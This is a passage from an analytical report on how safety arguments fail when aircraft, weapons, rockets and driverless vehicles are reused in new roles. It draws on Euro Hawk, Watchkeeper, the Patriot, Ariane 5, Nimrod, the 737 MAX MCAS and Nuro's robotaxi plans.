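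Certification costs much the same however many aircraft it covers. By Grübel's figures, Germany would have paid €150 million per aircraft for safety evidence, as well as €150 million for the aircraft itself. With 40 drones, the evidence would have cost €15 million each. A country that buys a few drones designed by others therefore saves on design but has few aircraft over which to spread the cost of showing they are safe.

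Grübel was defending the minister who cancelled the project, so he had a reason to prefer a high estimate. The makers disputed the estimate, and Aviation Week's *German Euro Hawk Probe Highlights Differing Cost Estimates* reported that Northrop Grumman and the minister still disagreed widely about costs. EuroHawk GmbH, the joint company, called reports of excessive certification costs inaccurate and said the system had flown "flawlessly and safely" throughout its tests.

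That record is only weak evidence of safety. AIN reported a plan for 15 flights in total. Even if all 15 went perfectly, the rule of thumb for failure-free trials implies that the serious failure rate could still be nearly one flight in five. Certification depends on design evidence because no affordable number of test flights can show that an aircraft is safe enough to share airspace with airliners.

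### How Germany found out so late

Germany had warnings from the start. In 2001 General Harald Kujat, then the country's most senior soldier, wrote that a great deal remained to be done about approval for controlled airspace before Germany could build any large drone. Spatz quoted this in the debate to blame the previous government, but Kujat wrote it without the benefit of hindsight. Spatz also quoted the head of the military's aircraft test centre, who told the inquiry that such questions had been left "on a low flame".

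The federal audit office reached a similar view. According to Grübel, its witness called the negotiations before 2006 naive because officials had either missed or misjudged the certification risks. Shephard Media's *Inquiry investigates Euro Hawk failures* reported that the auditor Angelika Bauch told the inquiry that "project controls did not work" and that the ministry should have reassessed the programme in 2011.

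The problem was easy to postpone because the prototype flew on a provisional permit. Such a permit supports only the claim that one aircraft can make a few carefully planned flights, while approval of the design for normal service requires support for a much broader one. Spatz argued that the planners had accepted from the start that they might end up with one working aircraft and no approval for the rest.

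Even the narrow claim had to be updated when the government later wanted to fly the same prototype again to test the sensor. The Bundestag's *Vorbereitung neuer Testflüge mit der Spionagedrohne Euro Hawk* reports that the government identified 43 tasks for renewing the provisional permit, including software and hardware changes and new versions of the hazard analyses.

The sensor was the main thing Germany could hope to keep. It accounted for €360 million of the €662 million committed to the project, according to the Atlantic Council's *German Defense Minister Says Euro Hawk Termination Partly Due to US Export*. Government members said it worked and could go into another aircraft. The Social Democrat Rainer Arnold replied that its operational tests had never taken place, so the money was practically wasted. Both could be true, because the sensor had picked up signals on test flights but had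 not yet done its job for an actual user.

### Triton: the same design over the sea

The MQ-4C Triton, the US Navy's version of the Global Hawk, watches ships and coastlines. The Bundestag's 2017 paper *Beschaffung der hochfliegenden Spionagedrohne Triton durch die Bundeswehr* lists ice protection, a weather radar function and a system for avoiding other aircraft among the features the design included by then. The first two suit a patrol drone that may have to descend through cloud for a closer look at a ship. A drone that stays above the weather meets ice mainly during climb and descent.

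Each addition also makes Triton less like the Global Hawk, and the Global Hawk's flight record, however long, cannot show that Triton's ice protection works.

Triton's formal operational testing, which would show how well the whole system does its job, has not begun. The Navy meant to start in January 2023, but the test office, DOT&E, did not approve the plan because faults in the signals-collection equipment made realistic tests impossible. DOT&E's latest entry, *MQ-4C Triton*, covers fiscal 2025 and reports that those faults still hinder testing.

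The Navy declared Triton ready for missions in July 2023. Since then it has sent five newer Triton configurations into service without operational tests of whether they are effective or suitable, although testers flew three dedicated flights in December 2024 to assess the signals equipment. The Navy is also likely to declare the MQ-25 ready for missions before testing ends.

How much is known depends on the job:

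- **Taking images:** The configuration declared ready in 2023 performed about as well as an earlier one. The effect of all the later changes is unknown.
- **Collecting signals:** Its effectiveness is unknown, although this is now the main mission. The Navy has not yet demonstrated a reliable way to get the data off the aircraft.
- **Staying available:** The 2023 configuration was unlikely to be reliable enough for the planned pace of flights.

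A faulty signals receiver won't make the aircraft crash, so this record is mostly about the drone's usefulness. It doesn't show that reusing the airframe was a mistake, because a newly designed drone could have had the same trouble with its receivers. The Navy has a strong reason to hurry, because the law does not let it retire its old EP-3E signals aircraft until replacements can do the job at least as well. But fielding six configurations in a row soon makes test results out of date.

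Germany considered buying Tritons to carry its ISIS sensor. This time, Northrop Grumman reportedly promised to release documents that the US government had kept secret for Euro Hawk, and Germany's new military aviation authority gave an encouraging first forecast. The authority could also benefit from the US Navy's large certification effort. That would have answered the main objection of 2013. Germany nevertheless abandoned the uncrewed option again in 2020, citing cost and what that option could achieve by 2025, according to a parliamentary paper (Bundestag, 2020).

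### Watchkeeper: an inherited design in British weather

Watchkeeper kept the surveillance mission of the drone it was based on. According to Defense Industry Daily's *The UK's Watchkeeper ISTAR UAV*, a joint venture led by the defence firm Thales won a contract worth around £700 million in 2005 to develop it from the Hermes 450, made by the Israeli company Elbit. In the meantime, the British Army leased Hermes 450s, which flew more than 86,000 hours over Iraq and Afghanistan, with eight crashes in Afghanistan by 2013, according to The War Zone's *The UK Has Spent Nearly 15 Years Developing Watchkeeper Drones*. That is at least one crash for every 10,750 hours.

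The weather was different at home. If 1% of the leased drones' hours were in cold, wet cloud, only those 860 hours would be direct evidence about a rainy approach to a Welsh airfield, and they would have been flown by an aircraft with different equipment.

Watchkeeper drones crashed at West Wales Airport in October 2014 and at Boscombe Down in southern England in November 2015. Two more crashed into the sea off Wales within seven weeks in early 2017, and the army grounded the remaining 52 for four months, as The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017) reported.

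The army and Thales had both described Watchkeeper as able to fly in all weathers. After the inquiry into the 2015 crash, the head of the Defence Safety Authority, which investigates British military accidents, said that nobody should still consider it an all-weather drone. His judgment narrowed the conditions in which anyone could claim that it was safe. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability 'not true'* attributes two of the drone's crashes to bad weather combined with software flaws.

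Lieutenant General Felton, a later head of the authority, made a more fundamental criticism in the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019). He wrote that the ministry and Thales had "an incomplete level of detailed technical understanding" of the system, according to Janes. If neither the contractor that writes the safety case nor the ministry that accepts the risk fully understands the design, the case can omit a hazard without anyone noticing.

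One of the crashes suggests how that might happen. Janes reported that the likely cause was a computer failure in the flight controls that also disabled a backup component. Safety arguments often rely on a backup being independent of the component it backs up, which is false if the same failure can disable both. Finding such a failure requires detailed knowledge of how the parts connect.

The link between these crashes and the change of use is weaker than in Germany's case. It is unclear from the criticism whether the faults came from the Hermes 450 or from later changes to it. The War Zone suggested that an unusual navigation system might have carried over from the leased drones and caused trouble. It is clearer that Britain inherited a design without everything its engineers needed to know about it. The inquiries recommended more than 50 modifications, along with changes to procedures.

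### Where reuse paid off

The leased Hermes 450s are good evidence for reusing an existing drone. The army needed surveillance quickly, and it flew them for tens of thousands of hours. Watchkeeper was meant to build on the same design, but The Register reported that it had cost more than £1.2 billion over 12 years. By 2015 it had flown 146 hours on active duty. Britain announced in November 2024 that it would scrap the Watchkeeper fleet to save money, according to Jennings in *UK to scrap Watchkeeper as cost-saving measure*.

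Arming the Predator was also quick. In both wars, military or intelligence officials could accept the risk without a civil authority's agreement. The people living under the airspace had no say in what counted as an acceptable risk. Not needing civil approval accounts for much of the speed, so speed is poor evidence of safety. The Predator kept flying despite frequent crashes. Euro Hawk ended up in storage, although it had a clean record by its makers' account.

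Euro Hawk's certification trouble did not rule out certifying other Global Hawks. NATO planned to have Italian authorities approve its own newer version, according to a government answer to the Bundestag, and Grübel thought Germany might consider that version if Italy approved it. Reuse depends on both the aircraft and what a particular authority will accept. Germany could have checked this at little expense by asking its certifiers in 2006 for a list of the documents they needed, and refusing to sign until Northrop Grumman showed it could supply them.

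## Accident inquiries: old assumptions in a new role

Accident inquiries often identify which assumption from a system's old role turned out to be wrong, which programme records rarely do. Investigators work backwards from a death or a loss through wreckage, computer memory and old design papers, and sometimes find an assumption made for the original use that nobody checked for the new one.

The four accidents below involve an air defence battery, a rocket, a patrol aircraft and an airliner. Some were highly automated and others had a full crew, but none was fully autonomous as a driverless car is. The patrol aircraft's fault lay in a fuel valve and a hot pipe. The accidents are still relevant because a safety argument can fail in the same way whether a person or a computer is in control.

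### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

The US Army designed the Patriot air defence system to protect Europe from Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. Each battery would stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf War the Army used it for the first time against Scuds, Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound. The Army also left most batteries in permanent positions.

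On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an incoming Scud, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for over 100 hours. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the system's computer handled time.

When the radar detects something that could be a Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and searches only that area, called the range gate. It bases the prediction on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection.

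The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so after an hour it read 36,000. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer could hold only 24 bits. Its stored value was too small by about 0.000000095, which made the error after 100 hours:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

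A Scud travels several hundred metres in a third of a second. The last column of the table applies the same clock error to an aircraft flying at twice the speed of sound.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Range gate shift for a Scud (metres) | Shift for a fast aircraft (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 46 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 230 |

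Army officials told GAO that the system loses track of a Scud once the gate has shifted by half its width, which happens after about 20 hours. If the same limit applied to aircraft, the battery would have to run for about 60 hours before it lost track of a fast one, but its designers expected it to move after a few hours. The report's distances for Scuds imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, which is faster than the speed it gives for a Scud. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much to track a Scud.

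The Patriot's tracking depends on the interval between two detections, so if both times had the same error, it would mostly cancel out. In a 1992 article for SIAM News, the mathematician Robert Skeel argued that the errors differed. Programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to help the Patriot cope with fast missiles, he wrote, but had not used it everywhere it was needed, so the computer subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one. If he is right, this partial adaptation to the new job helped cause the failure.

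The Army had evidence of the problem two weeks before the attack. American commanders had decided not to attach data recorders to their batteries because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used recorders, and on 11 February their data showed a 20% shift after eight hours of operation. Army officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for that long. They corrected the software anyway, but did not work out how many hours of operation would make a battery useless.

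On 21 February the project office warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

A correct clock would have allowed the battery to engage the Scud, though the interceptor might still have missed. The assumption carried over from the Patriot's old role was that crews would not leave it running for days. That was reasonable for a battery hiding from Soviet aircraft, but not for one guarding an air base.

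### Ariane 5's first flight

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, an uncrewed launch on 4 June 1996. Its guidance unit was almost the same as the one that had worked well on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to one number that grew too large.

The unit calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed as a 64-bit number, then converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Suppose the value peaked at 12,000 on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, so if the value grew in proportion, it would reach 60,000. On the real flight, the conversion failed and the unit shut itself down.

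Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of conversion failure and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. On Ariane 4, this was true of the variable whose conversion later failed. But the source code did not include this reasoning, and the board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

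The calculation that failed aligned the guidance unit before launch and had no use in flight, but the software kept running it for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This feature dated from earlier Ariane rockets. If a countdown stopped in the last few seconds, the launch team could restart it quickly instead of waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. They had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but engineers kept it so that the rocket's software would match its predecessor's.

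The board presumed that they were also reluctant to change software that worked. That is usually sensible, since any edit can introduce a fault, but here leaving the code alone meant running it in conditions its developers had never considered.

Ariane 5's backup guidance unit ran the same software as the active unit and had failed a fraction of a second before it. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

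Shutdown is a good safe state for a faulty unit if faults are random, because the backup is probably healthy, but it does not work for a design error that both units share. The board thought the units should have kept sending their best estimates instead.

Tests could have revealed the problem. The supplier had tested the unit in harsher physical conditions than Ariane 5 required, but never with the rocket's trajectory. Engineers had planned to include real guidance units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified.

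The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted that the reasons for this decision were technically valid, but saw "a definite risk" in treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation. Such reasoning was in effect a proven-in-use argument without the usual check that the old conditions are close enough to the new ones. No Ariane 4 flight had exposed the software to a build-up of horizontal speed as rapid as Ariane 5's.

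### Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a British maritime patrol aircraft based on the Comet airliner. In April 1982, during the Falklands War, the Ministry of Defence asked how quickly the aircraft could be equipped to refuel in flight. According to Avro Heritage Museum's *Falklands Crisis 1982*, a Nimrod was flying with a refuelling probe two weeks later, and the system was fully cleared in the air three days after that. British Aerospace fitted a permanent version in about 1989.

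By 2006 the Royal Air Force was using Nimrods for surveillance over land in Afghanistan. On 2 September that year, the crew of Nimrod XV230 received fire and smoke warnings within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling from a tanker over Helmand Province. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*).

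Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which a training company republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, identifies three design changes that contributed to the fire:

- **About 1969:** Hawker Siddeley fitted a duct that carried very hot air between the engines.
- **About 1979:** British Aerospace added a cooling pack supplied by the same hot air, so the duct was often hot throughout a flight.
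- **About 1989:** The permanent refuelling system made it possible for a tank to overflow in flight.

The most likely sequence began when fuel overflowed through a valve during refuelling. The fuel ran back along the outside of the fuselage, seeped in through joints further aft and reached the hot duct. The Military Aviation Authority points out that in this sequence the valve and the duct both worked as designed. Checking each part on its own would not have revealed the danger, which came from how close the two were to each other.

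Refuelling may not have caused the fire. The military's board of inquiry thought a leaking fuel coupling was as likely a cause as an overflow during refuelling. Haddon-Cave considered an overflow more likely because of later evidence, but kept the coupling as the second possibility. If the coupling leaked, the aircraft might have caught fire even without its new role, although the fire's timing suggests that refuelling was involved.

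### What was wrong with the Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod had no safety case when it gained its refuelling role. New regulations required one in 2002, and BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on it between 2001 and 2005. This was a chance to examine all three changes together. Haddon-Cave called the resulting safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the accident.

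Several of its claims did not match the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority compares them with what investigators found:

| Claim in the safety case | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| The bay had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely throughout flights |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler | Some parts had gaps or no insulation, and some insulation was in poor condition |
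| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 such leaks a year in 1988 |

The estimated leak rate was easy to check. If it was for a whole aircraft, the fleet would have had to fly 30 million hours a year to produce 30 leaks, which would take more than 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open, including the fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230, and gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The ministry's project team later classed that hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

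Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But no Nimrod had refuelled in flight for the first 13 of those years, and the permanent refuelling system was newer still. The record also included warnings. Crews and engineers knew from experience that fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling and get back into the fuselage, and in 2004 a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod.

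People who flew and maintained the aircraft could have corrected some of the errors in the safety case. However, few staff at the Nimrods' base knew it existed, and the complete version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

The Nimrod is the least clear-cut example of a change of use, because its safety case counted on a fire suppression system that the aircraft did not have, which would be wrong for any mission. It has something in common with the Watchkeeper crashes, where the British Ministry of Defence and its contractor did not fully understand the drone they were operating.

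### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. In certain steep turns at high speed, this made the nose rise too easily. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that pushes the nose down by adjusting the horizontal tail.

The first version of MCAS acted only if both the wing's angle to the air and the g-force were high. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 test pilots found a similar handling problem close to a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover it. A tail has less effect at low speed, so engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A slow stall doesn't involve a high g-force, so they also removed that condition. MCAS now depended on the wing's angle to the air, which it read from a single sensor on each flight.

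Each step made sense for the problem the engineers were trying to solve. But together, the steps gave the software about four times as much authority and removed an independent check on when it should act.

Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, two levels below catastrophic, and this rating allowed the system to rely on one sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the tail's movement and counter it within about four seconds. MCAS moved the tail at 0.27 degrees per second, so the original version would have reached its limit after just over two seconds, and a slow response would have made little difference. The later version could keep moving the tail for more than nine seconds and start again five seconds after a pilot corrected it, which made the pilot's response time much more important.

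Boeing did not send documents detailing the change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, according to a 2020 report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general. FAA flight test staff knew about the wider role, but key certification engineers did not, so they were judging the safety of a version that Boeing no longer planned to sell.

Crashes of a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019 killed 346 people. On the Lion Air flight, an angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS, an automated flight-control function, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Indonesian investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to malfunctions had followed industry guidelines but were wrong. The other causes they listed included the sensor's poor calibration and missing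 maintenance records.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the tail movement, but not to the sensor fault that could cause it. That fault also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree, so the pilots had to work out what was happening amid several alarms. A House of Representatives committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012. The test came before the redesign, but it gave Boeing a reason to re-examine the four-second assumption when it increased the software's authority.

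### How the four arguments broke

The accidents provide examples of all five ways a change of use can break a safety argument.

| What went wrong with the argument | Examples |
|---|---|
| A new hazard appeared | Nimrod: refuelling could spill fuel that reached a hot duct |
| The safe state stopped being safe | Ariane 5: both guidance units shut down because of the same design error |
| Rare conditions became common | Patriot: batteries ran for days instead of hours. Ariane 5: every flight built up horizontal speed quickly |
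| An assumption about people or equipment no longer held | Patriot: crews would not run a battery for days. 737 MAX: a slow response by the pilots became far more dangerous |
| The evidence described a different configuration | 737 MAX: certification engineers knew only about the weaker version of MCAS |

Ariane 5 is the clearest example, because the software was almost unchanged and investigators reproduced the failure by running the software with data from the real flight. The Patriot's old use was well known, so anyone who compared "a few hours at one location" with a permanent position could have seen the difference, though they would still have needed to connect it to the clock. The 737 MAX kept the same job, carrying passengers, but the operating domain of one of its functions changed. An organisation that looks only for new missions could easily miss such a change.

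In all four accidents, someone already had useful evidence. The Army had the Israeli data, the Ariane engineers had the new trajectory, Nimrod crews had seen fuel escape during refuelling, and Boeing had the simulator result. More testing might have helped, but so might giving that information to whoever was relying on the assumption.

### Hindsight and missing successes

The relevant evidence is much easier to pick out after an accident. Before the Ariane 5 launch, the trajectory data would have been one item among many. Reviewers on such a programme successfully deal with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures", as the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board acknowledged, but an inquiry reports on the one they missed. The Army's response to the Israeli data also looks better given what officials knew at the time. They confirmed the problem and released a correction within five days of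 receiving the data.

Inquiries also tend to find the kind of cause their sponsors ask about. A congressional subcommittee asked GAO to determine whether a software problem was involved at Dhahran. The government asked Haddon-Cave to examine the broader issues behind the loss of XV230, and he found organisational failures going back years. The two reports might have emphasised different causes if their instructions had been swapped.

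A more serious problem is that nobody holds an inquiry when reuse succeeds. Suppose organisations give 100 systems new jobs, 84 of the systems have an important unchecked assumption, and four of those 84 fail. Although the other 80 would have been fine, inquiries would find an unchecked assumption behind every accident, which might suggest that such assumptions nearly always lead to disaster.

The same systems also had successes. The alignment software worked on Ariane 4, and once saved a launch team a long wait. Nimrods refuelled in flight for 24 years before XV230 was lost. These successes don't show that the reuse was safe, but any estimate of how often reuse goes wrong must include them. The four accidents were chosen because they are famous, so they can show how an old assumption causes harm but not how often it does.

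Accident inquiries also can't show that designing a new system is safer than reusing an old one. A new guidance unit for Ariane 5 would not have had Ariane 4's alignment feature, but it might have had faults of the kind that Ariane 4's flights had exposed and engineers had fixed in the old unit.

### Whether safety cases encourage confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In a 2011 paper, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, whose definition of a hazard Diemert and Weber use, argued that safety cases encourage it. She thought engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, when they should look for ways it could be unsafe.

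Haddon-Cave (2017) made a similar complaint in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, which lists "self-fulfilling prophesies" among 12 common shortcomings. He was also wary of Goal Structuring Notation, the diagram notation that Kelly and McDermid use to trace changes, because the top box usually contains the conclusion that the system is safe. He had seen diagrams several yards long and warned that complexity can give false comfort.

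The false claim about fire suppression on the Nimrod is good evidence for the critics. The Military Aviation Authority notes that it could have discouraged people from thinking further about a fire in that bay. In this respect the safety case may have been worse than none, because a blank entry might have prompted somebody to check.

Defenders reply that the problem is how people write and review safety cases. Haddon-Cave himself called them "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and having the armed services write them with help from the people who fly and maintain the equipment. McDermid and Kelly suggested arguing that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe. Kelly also stressed that a safety case needs a skilled critic as well as a skilled author. The criticisms have had some influence beyond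 aviation; Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, devotes an appendix of its guidance for inspectors to the Nimrod shortcomings.

The other accidents partly support the defenders. Nobody has blamed a safety case for the Patriot or Ariane 5 failures, but engineers and officials still favoured the comfortable explanation. Army officials decided that the Israeli experience was unusual, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board criticised the view that software is correct until shown to be at fault. Nimrod staff trusted the aircraft's record before anyone wrote its safety case. The bias would therefore persist without safety cases.

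It is still unclear whether a typical safety case strengthens or weakens the bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, note that proponents have relied on theory and on "plausible, common-sense arguments". One bad example doesn't settle the matter either. A fairer test would give several teams the same system with the same planted faults. Half the teams would argue it was safe in a new role and half that it was unsafe, and researchers would count the faults each group found.

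Nobody has run such a test yet, but the critics' advice takes little effort to follow when a system's use changes. The bias is likely to be especially strong then, because the organisation wants the new role and already has a record of success. It could ask someone outside the project to write a counter-case, as Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, before reading the old safety case. On the Nimrod, that person might have started by asking the ground crew where spilled fuel went during refuelling.

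## Regulatory filings and road records: driverless vehicles given another job

Regulators have to judge driverless vehicles before anything goes wrong, so their files record what a company claimed about a vehicle's first job. An unusually clear example is Nuro, a Californian company. It told the US government that its delivery robot could be safer than a car because nobody would be inside, but its software now drives passenger cars.

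### Nuro's case for an empty vehicle

In October 2018 Nuro asked the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to exempt its R2X robot from three equipment rules. The robot had no seats or steering wheel and would carry groceries on neighbourhood streets at no more than 25 mph.

*Petition for Exemption from Certain Provisions of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard* (Ferguson, 2018) bases much of its safety argument on the absence of passengers. Without a glass windshield, the robot's front could be soft. It could make emergency stops and turns that "would not be plausible for a passenger-laden vehicle". If it could not avoid a collision, it could put people and occupied vehicles ahead of "its own contents and chassis". The company's *Nuro self driving car safety report*, from the previous month, called this "self-sacrifice".

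NHTSA granted the exemption in February 2020. According to the agency's announcement, it allowed up to 5,000 robots over two years and required Nuro to report on how they operated. The robots did not need mirrors or a standard windshield, and their rear cameras could stay on while they drove forwards.

NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) allows a robot to omit mirrors and a windshield, but does not approve how its software drives. It compares the robot with an almost identical one that has those parts. Neither would carry anybody, so leaving the parts out would not make the robot less safe. Federal equipment standards did not cover how well an automated system drives. NHTSA could act against a dangerous defect, but it had no reason to suspect one.

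Critics complained that the petition contained too little about the software's driving ability, its operating domain and its remote operators. The criticism was reasonable, but NHTSA's comparison did not cover those subjects. The exemption therefore gives Nuro almost no driving evidence it could reuse in another vehicle.

### Which claims lapse when people ride inside

In September 2024, Zhu and Ferguson (2024) announced in *Autonomy for All* that Nuro was expanding to "all roads, all rides", and the press reported that it was moving from delivery robots to licensing software. Uber now plans to offer rides in at least 35,000 Lucid vehicles driven by Nuro's system, starting with the Gravity, a large electric SUV.

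| Claim about the delivery robot | What happens to it in a Lucid with riders |
|---|---|
| A crash can't hurt anyone inside | It lapses |
| The robot can sacrifice itself to protect others | It lapses, because the riders might die too |
| It can brake and swerve harder than a car with passengers | It mostly lapses, and engineers need new limits |
| It is light and slow, so any impact is mild | It lapses |
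| Its soft front protects pedestrians | It lapses, because the Lucid has an ordinary car body |
| It pulls over after a serious fault | It needs a new argument about the people inside |
| Its steering, brakes, computers and sensors have backups | Engineers have to show this again for the Lucid |
| Its sensors cover every direction and never tire | It survives in outline, but the sensors have changed |

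If a driverless delivery vehicle is changed to carry passengers, swerving into a wall to avoid a pedestrian could kill the people inside rather than just ruin a load of groceries. Engineers therefore need a new rule for sharing risk between the people inside and outside the vehicle, and they can't derive it from tests of the old rule.

The claim about mild impacts fails by a wide margin. The robot weighed about 2,500 pounds empty, while a Gravity weighs roughly 6,000. Kinetic energy is proportional to weight and to the square of speed, so a Gravity at 45 mph has about eight times as much as the robot at 25 mph. If both brake equally hard, the Gravity also needs more than three times the distance to stop, so its software has to recognise a hazard from further away.

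When a driverless delivery vehicle is given passengers to carry, pulling over is still a sensible response to a fault, but it no longer ends the danger. Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), written for Texas, says that a car caught in snow, heavy rain or heavy fog will stop until the weather improves or a remote operator takes control. Groceries can wait in a stopped car, but a passenger might be ill or might open the door into traffic. Uber's robotaxi has cabin controls for contacting support or asking the car to pull over, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). Those controls help, but the safety case then has to consider that a frightened passenger may ask to stop somewhere dangerous.

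The braking argument also has a new boundary. Nuro's software requests a rate of deceleration, and the Lucid divides the braking between its motors and its hydraulic brakes. This boundary suits a contract between two modules of a safety case, in which Lucid guarantees how quickly the car slows after a request and Nuro guarantees that the request comes in time. The software and the car still need to be tested together on a wet hill with six people aboard.

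Some things improve in the new job. The Lucid has seat belts, airbags and a body that its maker had to certify under the ordinary rules for passenger cars, whereas the delivery robot belonged to a class of low-speed vehicles that had to meet only one main standard. In 2021 Nuro claimed that its delivery design reduced the number of vehicle occupants at risk. A robotaxi loses that advantage, although a robotaxi with one rider has no more occupants at risk than a private car with only a driver.

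### What Nuro has tested since

California had to modify Nuro's driverless testing permit in May 2026 before the company could test the Lucid Gravity robotaxi without a driver, according to TechCrunch's *Nuro receives driverless testing permit ahead of Uber robotaxi service launch*. Nuro had held the permit for six years, but it had covered only the company's low-speed delivery vehicle. The modified permit covers two counties and speeds of up to 45 mph. Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis* reported that Nuro needed two further approvals before it could charge the public for driverless rides.

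Nuro has also done a good deal of new testing, by its own account and in press reports:

- From May 2025 it tested on and around the Las Vegas Strip, which Nuro's *Driverless Insights Under Neon Lights* (2025) presents as preparation for future partners.
- From December 2025 it ran Gravitys around the clock in the Bay Area and Houston with a safety operator at the wheel. It then tested them empty on a closed course, with pedestrians and drivers who ignored the right of way, according to Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*.
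- From April 2026 Uber employees could book rides with a safety driver.
- In November 2026 it began driverless tests in four Bay Area cities. Employees will ride first, and the companies expect to admit the public in early 2027, as Maxwell (2026), in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*, reported.

This is a sensible form of staged deployment. Nuro's Texas plan also limits driverless cars to streets with speed limits of 45 mph or less, and allows highway driving at up to 70 mph only with an operator aboard.

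But the test cars changed between stages. Kothari reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that more than 100 Gravitys are in the driverless tests, all with hardware and software upgrades that the supervised cars lacked. The evidence from the supervised miles therefore comes from a slightly different configuration. Most of it still applies if the upgrades only added a spare power supply, but much less does if they changed how the car predicts what pedestrians will do.

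Nuro's software has probably also changed a lot since the delivery robot. Just Auto reports that the company's tests now cover an "end-to-end AI foundation model", a large model that learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions as a single system. Engineers can't easily isolate one part of it, such as pedestrian detection, and reuse that part's old test results.

The campaign group Consumer Watchdog objects that Nuro drove fewer miles in 2025 than in 2024 and had a higher rate of disengagements, when the software hands over or a safety driver takes control. The two years are hard to compare, because a company can raise its disengagement rate by testing on harder streets or telling its drivers to be more cautious. California's reporting year also ends in November, so the 2025 figures would include almost none of the Gravity's supervised testing, which began in December. The 2025 figures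 are a reason to ask for the Gravity's own figures, but they cannot replace them.

### Kodiak's trucks and the cost of stopping

Passengers complicate the act of pulling over. In a war zone, pulling over may be the wrong thing to do.

Kodiak, an American company, developed its driving system for long-haul trucks. In December 2023 it launched a military prototype, a Ford pickup that ran the same software with tougher sensor housings. In Truck & Off-Highway Engineering's *Kodiak adapts autonomous tech for military vehicles* (2024), Kodiak's technology chief, Andreas Wendel, explained the main difference. Civilian vehicles can safely pull over after a fault, he said, but military vehicles "need to be always available for remote operations" and may react differently depending on the mission.

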